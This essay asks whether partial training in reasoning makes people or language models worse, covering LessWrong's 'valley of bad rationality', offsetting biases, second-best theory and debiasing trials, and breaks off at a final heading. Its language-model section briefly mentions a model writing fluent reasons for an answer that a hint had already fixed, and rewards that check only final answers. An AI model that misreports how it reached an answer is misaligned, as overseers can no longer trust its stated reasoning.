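# Can partial training in reasoning make people or language models worse?

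## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

The "valley of bad rationality" is a supposed early period in which someone learning to reason better does worse than before they started. The phrase comes from LessWrong, a web forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. Many of its users had read about cognitive biases, the systematic errors that psychologists find in human judgement, and some came to suspect that a little of this reading does harm. The suspicion also matters to teachers and psychologists who practise debiasing, which is training or instruction meant to reduce a systematic error in judgement. Similarly, developers now train language models to write out reasoning before they answer, and a model partway through that training might make more mistakes than it did at the start.

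Someone who believes in the valley thinks that the early part of instruction in reasoning can make people worse at it, and that those who stop there may stay worse. Most people expect instruction to help at every stage, if only slightly at first. Both can agree that the full course is worth taking.

### Where the claim came from

The best-known early statement of the claim is *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI. Yudkowsky once told his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time, and added that she should apply this scepticism to herself too. She replied that the finding was great and that she would use it all the time. An acquaintance who learned the same result decided that nobody can trust experts, then forecast the future with an elaborate extrapolation of his own,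 which he did not seem to doubt. Yudkowsky warned him that clever people can argue themselves into error. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer without identifying a flaw in what he said. Yudkowsky calls this a "Fully General Counterargument", an objection that anyone can raise against any argument, good or bad.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that knowledge of biases gives more ammunition to people who already argue one-sidedly. For support beyond anecdote, he cites a 2006 study by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge. Among other things, it reported a sophistication effect, meaning that more knowledgeable people are more biased towards their own side. Other researchers make the same claim about people who are good with numbers. Yudkowsky spent thirty minutes of his next lecture on biases warning about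 one-sided argument, and he resolved never to mention overconfidence to an audience that had not heard that warning first.

The anecdotes are weak evidence. His mother may have been teasing, and the acquaintance may have extrapolated just as badly before he heard of overconfidence. The essay also describes only the harm, while the later claim adds that further study will undo it.

The promise of recovery and the name "valley of bad rationality" came two years later. A LessWrong user wrote that his life had taken a sharp downturn since he gave up his religion. His girlfriend, a believer, had left him after six painful months, and he had been miserable and ineffective since. He wrote that this was perhaps the valley that Phil Goetz, another user, had spoken of. Yudkowsky quoted the comment in *Incremental Progress and the Valley* (2009), where he argued that a single step towards rationality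 need not pay off. He based the promise of recovery on his own experience alone, writing that the long road "leads out of the valley and higher than before", and conceded that no given person is sure to get that far.

In *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (September 2009), Goetz argued that every culture passes on some dangerous ideas, together with illogical blind spots that stop people from acting on them. Someone who learns to reason consistently may lose the blind spots but keep the ideas. His main example is religious converts, who try to follow rules that people raised in the faith have learned to ignore. He concluded that removing one false belief does not guarantee better reasoning and may make it worse.

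In *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* (2010), Anna Salamon moved the question from beliefs to actions. She wrote that most people act from habit, emotion or imitation and make up the reasons afterwards, so bad theories do them little damage. Those who start to choose their actions from theory are exposed to every error in it, and for many of them early steps towards rationality "go unrewarded". Her examples range from early Communists to friends so strict about literal honesty that they refused to click on the user agreements of video games. One reader objected that several of her cases show people putting ideals above personal gain, which is different from putting reasoning above instinct. The objection is fair, because a person can die for a cause without having reasoned much about it. Salamon's remedy was to check the track record of each way of thinking and trust it only where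 it had done well. She later taught at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020) she was still asking how to develop an art of reasoning that helps people instead of harming them.

The forum's reference entry, LessWrong's *Valley of Bad Rationality*, is more guarded than any of these posts. It says that beginners "sometimes appear to be worse off than they were before", and that someone else may then allege a later improvement. An earlier version attributed the promise of improvement to people with more experience at rationality. Editors weakened "claim" to "allege", and one noted that the valley is "not a universal experience", according to LessWrong's edit log. In 2011 a user proposed the milder name "valley of incomplete rationality". Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that "bad" was the better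 word, because the idea is that a person can get even worse than before. A test of the claim therefore shouldn't count learners who improve slowly, or who slip back a little after early gains, as having been in the valley.

### What "worse" can mean

The man who lost his girlfriend was worse off, but by his own account his beliefs had become more accurate. The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *The Costs of Rationality*, defined rationality as having beliefs as accurate as one's information allows, and warned that it can make a person less popular, loved or successful. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *Some potential dangers of rationality training*, suggested that training may take away the benefits of overconfidence, such as motivation and some protection against depression. Both may be right even if a trainee makes fewer mistakes at every stage. The question here is whether partial training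 makes the judgements themselves worse, which can happen in four ways.

The clearest evidence of harm would be lower accuracy on the trained task. For example, a reader taking a course on spotting false headlines might sort 100 headlines, 50 true and 50 false. Before the course, she rejects 30 of the false ones and mistakenly rejects 10 of the true ones, so she is right on 70. If she rejects 40 of the false ones after the course and still only 10 of the true ones, she is right on 80. Her discrimination, meaning how well she tells true headlines from false ones, has improved.

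Now suppose that she comes out of the course rejecting 40 of the false headlines but also 20 of the true ones. She is right on 70, exactly as before. What has changed is her response bias, a general lean towards one answer whatever the item; here the lean is towards "false". Psychologists often separate the two with a formula from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of false headlines that she rejects, F is the share of true headlines that she rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Before the course, H is 0.6 and F is 0.2, which gives a d′ of about 1.09. After the course, H is 0.8 and F is 0.4, so d′ is still about 1.09. A tester who showed her only false headlines would have reported that her rejection rate rose from 60% to 80% and called the course a success.

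Training can also lower accuracy elsewhere, when learners apply a rule where it does not fit. Suppose the same reader, with her new suspicion, reads a news feed in which 80 of 100 headlines are true. At her old rates she would have rejected 12 of the 20 false headlines and 16 of the 80 true ones, and been right on 76. At her new rates she rejects 16 false and 32 true, and is right on 64. Her discrimination has not changed. The extra suspicion did not lower her accuracy when half the headlines were false, but she gets 12 fewer right when most are true. Salamon's friends with the video games are a real-life example, because they applied a sound rule about honesty in a setting where almost nobody needs it.

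Partial training can also worsen calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Suppose a student answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and says on average that he is 65% sure, a gap of 5 points. After some lessons, he gets 65 right and says he is 85% sure. He now knows more, but the gap has grown to 20 points, so his confidence is a worse guide to when his work needs checking.

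The remaining way, described in Yudkowsky's essay, is that people may use the skill more one-sidedly. Psychologists call reasoning motivated when it is steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. It often produces rationalization, which is giving reasons for a conclusion reached on other grounds. *Dangerous Knowledge*, by Nesov, Dixon-Luinenburg and colleagues, describes how learning might make this worse, as people look for biases only in arguments they disagree with and so become less able to change their minds. A bias blind spot, which is seeing oneself as less biased than others, would make the habit hard to notice.

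An ordinary test can miss this kind of harm. Imagine a student who reads ten flawed arguments for her own side and ten against it. Before a logic course, she catches the flaws in 3 of the arguments for her side and 4 of those against it. After the course, she catches 3 and 9. Her score has risen from 7 out of 20 to 12, but the flawed arguments she misses now favour her side by 7 to 1, up from 7 to 6.

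### The same question for language models

A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Because this reasoning becomes part of the text, a correct intermediate result can help with the rest of the problem, and an early mistake can cause later ones. A user can ask for a chain of thought in the prompt. Developers also train some models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before answering.

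In self-critique, a model reviews its own answer and may revise it. It gets no outside feedback on whether the answer was right, so a revision can correct an error or replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Developers mostly use two methods to teach language models to reason. In supervised fine-tuning, they train an existing model further on example answers, often with the reasoning written out, and the model learns to imitate them. It may learn to write what looks like careful reasoning before it can reason carefully. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and the training rewards some of them, such as those with a correct final answer, which makes similar attempts more likely. A reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't directly check the intermediate steps.

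Each of the four kinds of deterioration has a counterpart in language models. A partly trained model might fail more mathematics problems, or work through simple questions at length and get them wrong. It might also overstate its confidence, or write fluent reasons for an answer that a hint in the question had already determined, which can happen even if the model doesn't want anything.

### What evidence a valley needs

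A valley is a fall in performance below the starting point followed by a recovery, so a study has to test the same people, or the same model, at several points in training. The invented scores below are percentages of correct answers on tests of equal difficulty.

| Pattern | Before training | After 2 hours | After 10 hours | After 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 70 | 62 | 68 | 80 |
| Lasting harm | 70 | 62 | 61 | 62 |
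| Setback above the start | 70 | 76 | 72 | 80 |
| Steady gain | 70 | 72 | 75 | 80 |

A study that tested people only before training and after 40 hours would find the same ten-point gain in the valley, the setback and the steady gain. A study that stopped at two hours could not distinguish a valley from lasting harm. Most people who worry about debiasing courses would also want to know about lasting harm, perhaps even more, but it is a different finding and calls for different advice, since a learner in a valley should continue training and one whom the method harms should stop.

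Scores can fall after partial training by chance alone. Someone whose true level is 70% will typically score a few points above or below it on a test of 100 questions, and the difference between two such tests will typically be around six points. An eight-point fall in one person is therefore weak evidence, but the same average fall across 200 people would be hard to attribute to chance. When people are tested several times during training, their lowest score will often be below their first by chance. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the study and checking whether the fall appears at the same point in training.

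Testing the same people throughout also matters, because if those who do badly at two hours drop out, the average at 40 hours rises even though nobody has improved. A comparison group that takes the tests without the training helps to separate the effects of training from those of practice or boredom. Randomly assigning people to different amounts of training would work nearly as well as following one group. The more usual trial compares one amount of training with none. It can show that this amount does harm, which is good evidence for part of the claim, but it can't show how the effect changes as training increases.

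Models are easier to test than people in this respect. Developers can save copies of a model during training, known as checkpoints, and ask every copy the same questions. No copy gets practice from an earlier test, as a person tested repeatedly would.

Comparing skilled with unskilled people shows much less, because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as schooling or how strongly they held their views to begin with. Goetz's example of converts has this problem. A reader pointed out that conversion is voluntary and often drastic, so converts are likely to have been zealous already. Goetz also cites a count in which over half of 75 Muslim terrorists had attended a Western college, and suggests that exposure to Enlightenment ideas about reason had removed a protection. But the count includes only terrorists, so it doesn't show what share of people who attended such colleges harmed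 nobody, or how anyone reasoned before going. Even a careful comparison of skill levels wouldn't show whether the skilled had once been worse, or whether the moderately skilled will ever improve.

Switching a model's reasoning on and off usually compares the same trained model with itself, which avoids differences in background. But the comparison changes how much the model writes before answering, while the amount of training stays fixed. If the model scores lower with reasoning on, then written reasoning hurts that model on that task. This doesn't show that partial training caused the loss, because the model may have finished its training long ago. To tie the loss to half-learned reasoning, a researcher would have to repeat the comparison at several checkpoints and find that the loss appears early in training and later goes away.

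## Why could half-learned reasoning be worse than none?

Most skills improve with practice, so an early fall in performance needs an explanation. Yudkowsky gave a general one in *Incremental Progress and the Valley*. Mathematicians have proved that certain rules for weighing evidence and choosing under uncertainty are the best possible, but their theorems apply only to someone who follows the rules perfectly. No theorem shows that a flawed reasoner always does better by moving a little closer to the rules. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody has proved this because it is false.

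Following one more rule of ideal rationality can make a person's choices worse. Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, describes a car buyer who chooses by price but ignores differences of less than $1,000, and chooses by safety between cars that cost about the same. She prefers a $19,000 car with four stars for safety to an $18,600 car with two and a half, and prefers that one to a $17,800 car with one star. Yet she also prefers the one-star car to the four-star car, because it is $1,200 cheaper. Her preferences are circular, which a perfectly rational buyer's would not be. She could fix this by always choosing the cheapest car, but she would then make worse purchases, since she would pick the one-star car over both of the others.

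Even a step that an ideal reasoner would take can make an imperfect reasoner worse. For example, someone might put the chances of rain and of no rain at 60% each, though the two should add up to 100%. Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, argued that if a person with inconsistent probabilities like these revises them by the standard rule for learning from evidence, they may become more inconsistent, depending on what evidence she happens to see.

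### The theory of second best

Economists had a similar result half a century before Yudkowsky's essay. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster concluded that when some of the conditions for an ideal economy cannot be met, meeting the remaining ones is not always the best policy.

Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, quotes Lancaster's account of the example he used. An economy has three sectors. One is competitive, a monopolist the government cannot regulate controls another, and the government sets the price in the third. In an ideal economy, the government would set that price at marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. But the monopolist charges too much, so people already buy too little from him, and setting the regulated price at marginal cost could draw even more customers away. The best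 regulated price is therefore generally above marginal cost.

Besharov (2004), in *Second-Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, applied the theory to people. Suppose someone constantly overestimates what he can achieve but also puts too little weight on the future. His overconfidence may be what gets him to work today for a reward next year, so if his friends correct only the overconfidence, he may work too little. Besharov also concluded that correcting all of a person's known biases can still make his decisions worse if he has other biases that remain unknown, which should worry anyone who designs a course on biases.

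### Two errors that cancel

A manager is considering 100 projects. Each gains $1 million if it succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails, and their true chances of success range evenly from 0 to 1. The manager should accept those with a chance above 0.5, but he makes two mistakes. He overestimates every project's chance by 0.2, and he requires an estimated chance of at least 0.7. A project with a true chance of 0.5 looks to him like 0.7, so he still accepts exactly the right projects.

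| What he has corrected | Lowest true chance he accepts | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | $25 million |
| Optimism only | 0.7 | $21 million |
| Caution only | 0.3 | $21 million |
| Both | 0.5 | $25 million |

After a course that corrects only his optimism, he judges a project with a true chance of 0.6 correctly and turns it down. He now rejects about 20 good projects with chances between 0.5 and 0.7, worth $200,000 each on average, so he earns $4 million less even though his forecasts are now perfect.

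If he then learns to lower his bar to 0.5, his profit returns to $25 million but goes no higher, because his decisions were already right when he started. A manager whose errors cancelled less exactly would pass through a complete valley and finish above his starting point. A course that reduced both errors by the same amount each week would cause no fall in profit. One reader of *Some potential dangers of rationality training* similarly suggested that people who learn to ignore sunk costs (money or effort they can't recover) may abandon project after project if they haven't yet learned to judge which ones are worth finishing.

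The errors do not have to match exactly for a correction to do harm. If *o* is the manager's optimism and *c* is the amount by which his bar is too high, he accepts projects with true chances above 0.5 + *c* − *o*. His average loss, compared with perfect decisions, is

100 × (*c* − *o*)² million dollars.

Removing the optimism changes his loss to 100 × *c*², which is larger than before only if *c* is more than half of *o*. With optimism of 0.2 and a bar of 0.55, for example, his loss falls from $2.25 million to $0.25 million.

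Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017), in *Planning with Multiple Biases*, describe a case involving a more familiar pair of biases. A woman would gain 19 from a yoga class that takes effort worth 10. A basic gym membership costs 1, plus 2 if she attends the class, and a deluxe membership costs 4 with the class included. Immediate effort and spending feel twice as large to her as they are, and she hates to waste money she has already spent. Because she knows she has both biases, she buys the deluxe membership to make herself go, for a net gain of 5.

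Suppose she then learns to ignore sunk costs. She foresees that she would skip the class whichever membership she bought, so she buys neither, and her gain falls from 5 to 0. If she also stops exaggerating immediate costs, she buys the basic membership, attends, and gains 6.

### How often do real biases offset each other?

The manager's two mistakes resemble a pair that psychologists have documented. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique. They base forecasts on their plans for the current project and neglect how earlier projects turned out, which makes them too optimistic. They also consider each gamble alone and forget that gains and losses partly average out over many gambles, which makes them too cautious. The paper describes these biases as conflicting, but they would cancel only if they were of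 similar size in the same decisions.

There is good evidence that people are too cautious about modest risks. *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (Rabin and Bazerman, 2019) describes an experiment in which Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler offered students a package of 150 favourable gambles for real money. Only 49% accepted. On average, the students put the chance of losing money overall at 1 in 4, when it was about 1 in 300. Once they saw a picture of the true odds, 90% were willing to play. Correcting a single error helped here because the experimenters supplied the odds and the students had no optimistic forecasts offsetting their caution. Managers usually have to estimate their own odds. Rabin and Bazerman advise them to choose whatever is best on average and stop worrying about modest risks, but a manager who takes that advice and keeps his optimistic forecasts will accept some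 projects that lose money.

The British Treasury once had to correct a pair of errors like this. Officials who appraised public projects used a discount rate of 6% a year, so a benefit counted for roughly 6% less with each year of delay. When the Treasury minister Boateng (2003) announced a cut to 3.5%, he explained that the old rate had often implicitly covered other factors. From then on, officials would correct separately for the optimism that had long been a problem in appraisals. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gave them percentages to use, based on cost and time overruns in past projects.

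If the Treasury had cut the rate without correcting the optimism, the present value of a £100 million benefit due in 30 years would have risen from about £17 million to about £36 million. But the old rate can only have been a rough remedy for optimism, because a high discount rate mostly shrinks distant benefits. It makes little difference to underestimated building costs, which fall in the early years.

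Offsetting errors may be more common than they would be by chance. Another reader of *Some potential dangers of rationality training* compared the mind to a program in which one bug reverses a list and a second bug reverses it back. If evolution has produced both, a change that removes only one does harm and will not spread. Besharov similarly suggested that, if bad decisions tend to die out, the surviving mixture of biases may produce good decisions. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither establishes how many biases offset each other, or whether they still do so in circumstances unlike those in which they developed.

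The same correction can also help in one situation and hurt in another. In another example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a student can pass a course by finishing three projects within four weeks. Like the woman at the gym, she exaggerates immediate costs and hates to waste past effort. She knows that if she starts the course, she will leave two projects to the last week and then force herself through them, so she doesn't take it. Without the aversion to waste, she would know that she'd give up rather than cram, so she would do one project a week and pass. Learning to ignore sunk costs lowers the gym member's payoff from 5 to 0 but raises the student's from 0 to 5.5.

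### Knowing about a weakness but not its size

Partial knowledge can do harm even when a person has only one weakness. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2009), in *Futile Attempts at Self-Control*, considered a gambler who can put herself on casinos' exclusion lists so that she would have to travel further to gamble. Suppose that only a journey costing $50 or more would stop her. If she believes she has no problem, she signs no lists and gambles nearby. If she believes a $30 journey will stop her, she excludes herself from every casino that is cheaper to reach, then makes the $30 trip and gambles anyway. If her estimate is $45, she wastes $45. She is worse off as her estimate gets closer to the truth, until it reaches $50 and she stays at home.

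This result depends on her being certain of a wrong estimate. Heidhues and Kőszegi also showed that if she gives the truth some probability, raising that probability never makes her worse off. They add that if she could choose only between a few widely spaced levels of exclusion, a nearly correct estimate would often lead her to a sufficient one. A model of addiction by Ted O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) is more favourable to self-knowledge. In it, awareness of future lapses can increase or reduce consumption, but severe harm is plausible in realistic settings only when people are at least partly unaware of their problem.

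### Looking for flaws on one side only

Yudkowsky's earlier worry, that people use knowledge of biases to attack views they dislike, involves a different mechanism. Suppose each side of a dispute has ten arguments, five sound and five flawed. A reader favours one side, looks for flaws only in the other side's arguments, and accepts any argument in which she has found no flaw.

| Flaws she can spot | Welcome arguments accepted | Unwelcome arguments accepted | Arguments judged correctly |
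|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 of 20 |
| 2 in 5 | 10 | 8 | 12 of 20 |
| 4 in 5 | 10 | 6 | 14 of 20 |
| All | 10 | 5 | 15 of 20 |

The two sides are equally strong, and they look equally strong to her before she has learned anything. As she gets better at spotting flaws, she judges more of the individual arguments correctly, but her view of the whole dispute gets worse. With perfect skill, she thinks her own side has twice as many good arguments as the other. More of the same skill will never correct this, so her view of the dispute steadily worsens instead of dipping and then recovering.

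She would have to change which arguments she examines. If she checks a share *r* of the welcome arguments and all of the unwelcome ones, and spots a share *s* of the flaws in those she checks, then on average her side's lead is

5*s*(1 − *r*).

For any *r* below 1, the lead grows with her skill. If a course taught flaw-spotting in the first month and even-handed checking in the second, the lead could rise to 5 and then fall back to 0, but the second lesson would cause the fall. This supports Yudkowsky's decision to warn audiences about one-sided argument before telling them about overconfidence. She could also avoid the mistake without checking more arguments if she remembered that about half of those she hasn't examined are probably flawed.

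A Fully General Counterargument, such as dismissing every opponent as a sophisticated arguer, would do more damage, because she could use it to reject all ten opposing arguments.

### Does any of this make harm likely?

The examples so far are consistent with most partial training being helpful. If two biases push in the same direction, correcting one usually helps, and if nothing offsets an error, removing it helps too. A reader who checks both sides equally does not develop the imbalance shown in the table. Reasoning can also go wrong when errors build up over many steps or when revisions replace a right answer with a wrong one, but these failures do net harm only if they outweigh the mistakes that the extra reasoning prevents.

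In a passage that Besharov quotes, Lipsey and Lancaster denied that meeting more of the ideal conditions is guaranteed, or even likely, to be an improvement. Other economists have resisted this conclusion. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article from the *Cato Journal*, treats the theory as suitable for blackboard demonstrations but useless for public questions, where people need plausible arguments and cannot expect proofs. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that meeting the ideal conditions one at a time is the best policy in a wide range of cases where neither the ideal nor the best compromise is achievable. Lipsey (2012) disputed this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, arguing that the effect of any one change depends on its context. If Lipsey is right, no one can tell from theory alone whether a given lesson in reasoning will help.

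Yudkowsky's own answer to people who fear the first step was that they have no guarantee that a step backward would help either. In *Incremental Progress and the Valley* he added that arguments for keeping one's illusions usually consider only a single step, when refusing that step also means giving up the gains from all the steps that could follow. This is a good reply for people who intend to keep learning, but many courses on bias last an afternoon, and most people who attend one will never take another. For them it matters how often a single lesson does harm and how much, which we can learn only from trials.

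## Does training people to avoid biases improve their judgement?

Training usually helps a little, at least on tests of the biases it covers. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases among students* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) reviews 54 randomized trials of debiasing with 10,941 participants. Across 160 results from 41 studies, the estimated average benefit was *g* = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

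The statistic *g* is the difference between the average scores of the trained and untrained groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out individual scores are. If untrained students average 50 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.26 means trained students average 52.6. The average trained student then does better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

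Some students could still have got worse. If 80% of students improved by 0.4 standard deviations and the other 20% got worse by 0.3, the average gain would still be 0.26. The estimate may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues rated the risk of bias in every study as high or unclear, so weaknesses in design or reporting could have distorted the results. They also saw some risk that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished.

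*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the team's informal account of the review, reports that games worked better than lectures and that overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. Training hardly reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

### A semester of practice

A full course can apparently do much more. Bishop, Feltz and Conway, in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (2026), compared 113 students in two critical thinking classes with 284 students in three other introductory philosophy classes at the same university. The critical thinking students learned five rules:

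- A correlation alone does not show that one thing caused another.
- Ordinary results tend to follow extreme ones, so a recovery after a bad day may need no special explanation.
- Sunk costs are no reason to continue.
- Before accepting or rejecting an option, compare it with the best alternative.
- Independent events do not balance out, so a run of heads does not make tails more likely.

Bishop, who taught the course, introduced each rule with an easy case. In the one for the rule about alternatives, someone opens one of three envelopes, finds $5 and takes it without looking in the other two. Most students see the mistake, and with a little prompting they state the rule themselves and agree to follow it. Bishop and colleagues call this the commitment phase.

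The recognition phase took up the rest of the semester. Students worked on harder problems, with those for different rules mixed together, and had to notice which rule applied. A student who knew the rule about correlation might still judge the effectiveness of capital punishment by her politics. The teacher would then remind her of an easy case she had already got right.

At the start and end of the semester, students read short arguments and rated how much reason the facts gave them to accept the conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). In one argument, the fact was that crime in Moldova fell by 3% in the two years after a new law, and the conclusion was that the law had reduced crime. All the arguments in this table are flawed, so lower ratings are better.

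| Flaw in the argument | Trained, start | Trained, end | Untrained, start | Untrained, end | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers a cause from a correlation | 4.34 | 2.73 | 4.54 | 4.65 | 0.91 |
| Credits a routine recovery to an exercise | 4.52 | 2.04 | 4.74 | 4.96 | 1.42 |
| Counts a sunk cost | 5.37 | 1.41 | 5.53 | 5.55 | 2.01 |
| Ignores the alternatives | 5.38 | 2.24 | 5.38 | 5.65 | 1.35 |
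| Expects coin flips to balance out | 2.19 | 2.15 | 2.30 | 2.66 | 0.18 |

Like *g*, *d* expresses a difference in standard deviations. The course had no clear effect on responses to the coin-flip argument, probably because both groups had rejected it from the start. The other four effects are at least three times the average that Swaryandini and colleagues found.

Some of that advantage probably comes from the test. The test had one question per rule, always in the same format, and the critical thinking students had spent months practising the rules for a grade. The sunk-cost question asked whether a non-refundable $500 deposit on a beach house counts in favour of going to the beach. A student who remembers the rule can answer correctly even if she would still go to the beach to avoid wasting the money. Students also chose their own courses. The two groups began with similar scores, so a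 head start can't explain the gains, but those who chose critical thinking may have been readier to learn it.

Sixteen months after the course, Bishop and colleagues invited everyone to take a new test with different arguments. Only 94 did, 28 of them from the critical thinking classes. Those 28 still rated the same four kinds of flawed argument lower than the other 66 did, by 1.1 to 2.6 points. At the end of the semester, the gaps among these 94 people had been 1.9 to 3.8 points, so some of the benefit may have faded, though the new questions may account for part of the change. Bishop and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.83 to 1.06 for these four kinds of argument, but those figures combine all three tests, so they don't measure how much of the benefit remained after sixteen months.

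About three quarters of each group didn't return for the follow-up. The trained students who returned had scored within half a point of their group's averages at the end of the semester, so they probably weren't just the best learners, but they may have been the ones who remembered the course best. Florida State University (2026), where Bishop teaches, announced that the course corrected real-life instances of poor reasoning, but the students had rated written arguments online, and nobody observed their decisions in everyday life.

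### Better judgement or more suspicion?

An earlier study by Bishop and colleagues, with 147 trained and 248 untrained students, could not rule out that the course had simply taught students to distrust every argument. That change in response bias would also have lowered their ratings of flawed arguments, without improving their ability to tell flawed arguments from sound ones. Bishop and colleagues therefore added two sound arguments to the later study, each a repaired version of a flawed one.

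The sound version of the crime argument added that crime fell by only 1% in similar countries without the law. The other argument was against signing a contract that would lose $50,000 over the next year. The flawed version gave only that loss as a reason, while the sound version added that the best alternative was a different contract with a significant profit. Bishop and colleagues thought each sound argument deserved a rating of at least 4, which meant moderate reason.

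Before the course, the trained students rated the sound crime argument 4.21 and the flawed one 4.34, so on average they couldn't tell which was better. Afterwards they rated them 3.97 and 2.73. The gap between their ratings of the two contract arguments grew from 0.7 points to 3.6. The trained students had become better at telling sound arguments from flawed ones, and the untrained students showed no comparable improvement.

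The trained students also became slightly less willing to accept the sound arguments. Compared with the change among untrained students, their rating of the sound crime argument fell by 0.33 points and that of the sound contract argument by 0.17, though chance could explain both falls. If the falls were real, a general suspicion of arguments would account for about a fifth of the improvement on the flawed crime argument and a twentieth of the improvement on the flawed contract argument.

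The follow-up is a little more worrying, because the trained students rated two new sound arguments lower than the untrained students did (3.68 against 4.17, and 5.57 against 6.27). The larger gap was on an argument that a country should choose, from three health plans, the one with far better results than the others at about the same cost. Across the three tests, the two groups' ratings of sound arguments about what to do changed in significantly different ways. But part of that difference came from a rise in the trained students' ratings at the end of the semester, and there were only 28 trained students.

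Bishop and colleagues say it is unclear whether these results show that the course made some students too sceptical or that it taught them proper humility about how much an argument proves. Humility is a reasonable explanation for the crime argument, since countries that seem similar can differ in ways that affect crime. It is a less convincing explanation for the health plans, where the facts leave little room for doubt.

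Even a small increase in suspicion could matter outside the classroom. Five of the seven arguments in the test were flawed, so a suspicious student would do well on it. But like the headline reader described earlier, she would make more mistakes where most arguments are sound. The test had only two sound arguments, which is too few to show how many more mistakes she would make.

### What a single session can do

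Most debiasing training is much shorter than a semester. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which people were randomly assigned to watch a roughly 30-minute video or play a roughly hour-long computer game, each covering three biases. In one game, players search for a missing neighbour, make decisions that tend to bring out the biases, and get feedback on their mistakes.

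| | Fall in bias straight after | Fall in bias two or three months later |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% |
| First video | 19% | 20% |
| Second game | 32% | 24% |
| Second video | 26% | 19% |

In both experiments, the people who watched the video were better at recognizing and distinguishing biases straight afterwards than those who played the game, but the players reduced their own biases more. This supports Yudkowsky's warning that knowing about biases is not the same as avoiding them. However, the viewers also became less biased on average, while his essay suggests that some of them would get worse.

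Morewedge and colleagues' experiments had no untrained group to show how much people improve just by retaking the tests. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later experiment by Rhodes and colleagues that checked for this. People who had watched an unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later than straight after watching it, but the games reduced bias more. Practice may therefore explain some of the improvement in the earlier experiments, but probably not all of it.

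In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tried the missing-neighbour game on 290 business students and looked for an effect when the students did not expect a test. In an ordinary class, each student decided whether a motor-racing team should enter a race or withdraw. The possible winnings make racing attractive, but only students who compare two graphs with different scales will see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold weather. The case imitates the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

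Of the students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of those who had not. That is a reduction of about 19%, although the paper's summary gives 29%. Students picked their own training session instead of being randomly assigned, so better decision makers may have signed up for earlier dates. Sellier and colleagues checked this by looking only at the 94 students who played within three days of the case. The gap was larger among them, at 48% against 73%, which makes that explanation less likely.

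The only right answer in the case is to withdraw, so a game that just made students more timid would have looked equally successful. The trained students were less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues found that the effect of training remained when they controlled for confidence, but someone can be confident in a decision and still dislike risk. A second case, identical except that the graphs favoured racing, would have been a better test.

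Sellier and colleagues also present their result as an answer to an older worry that training could interfere with rules of thumb that usually work. Their result can't settle this, because they tested a case in which the usual rule fails, and the worry is about the cases in which it works.

Professionals can benefit from short training too. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained 118 master's students and 71 analysts who help a European government assess threats such as floods and terrorism. A 15-minute lecture and a group discussion of the racing case reduced confirmation bias by similar amounts in both groups. The bias fell on both general questions and questions about national risks. After the training, the analysts who completed both tests still gave the biased answer more than a third of the time.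 This study also lacked an untrained group, and the second test came straight after the training.

Better evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people estimate the chances of political and economic events. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a course in probability that lasted less than an hour. Over four years of tournaments, it improved accuracy by 6 to 11% compared with no training. *Better forecasting* adds that the forecasters trained in every year of the project, and some learned to think through scenarios instead of probability.

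Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to events that happen 80% of the time. She scores 0.04 when one happens and 0.64 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.16. If a course made her so cautious that she said 60% for the same events, her average would worsen to 0.20.

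Being suspicious of everything would therefore have hurt the trained forecasters, though not the students in the racing case. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that probability training improved both calibration and resolution, which is a forecaster's ability to give higher chances to events that go on to happen. Resolution is a kind of discrimination, so the training did more than shift everyone's forecasts in one direction.

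### Does the improvement last and spread?

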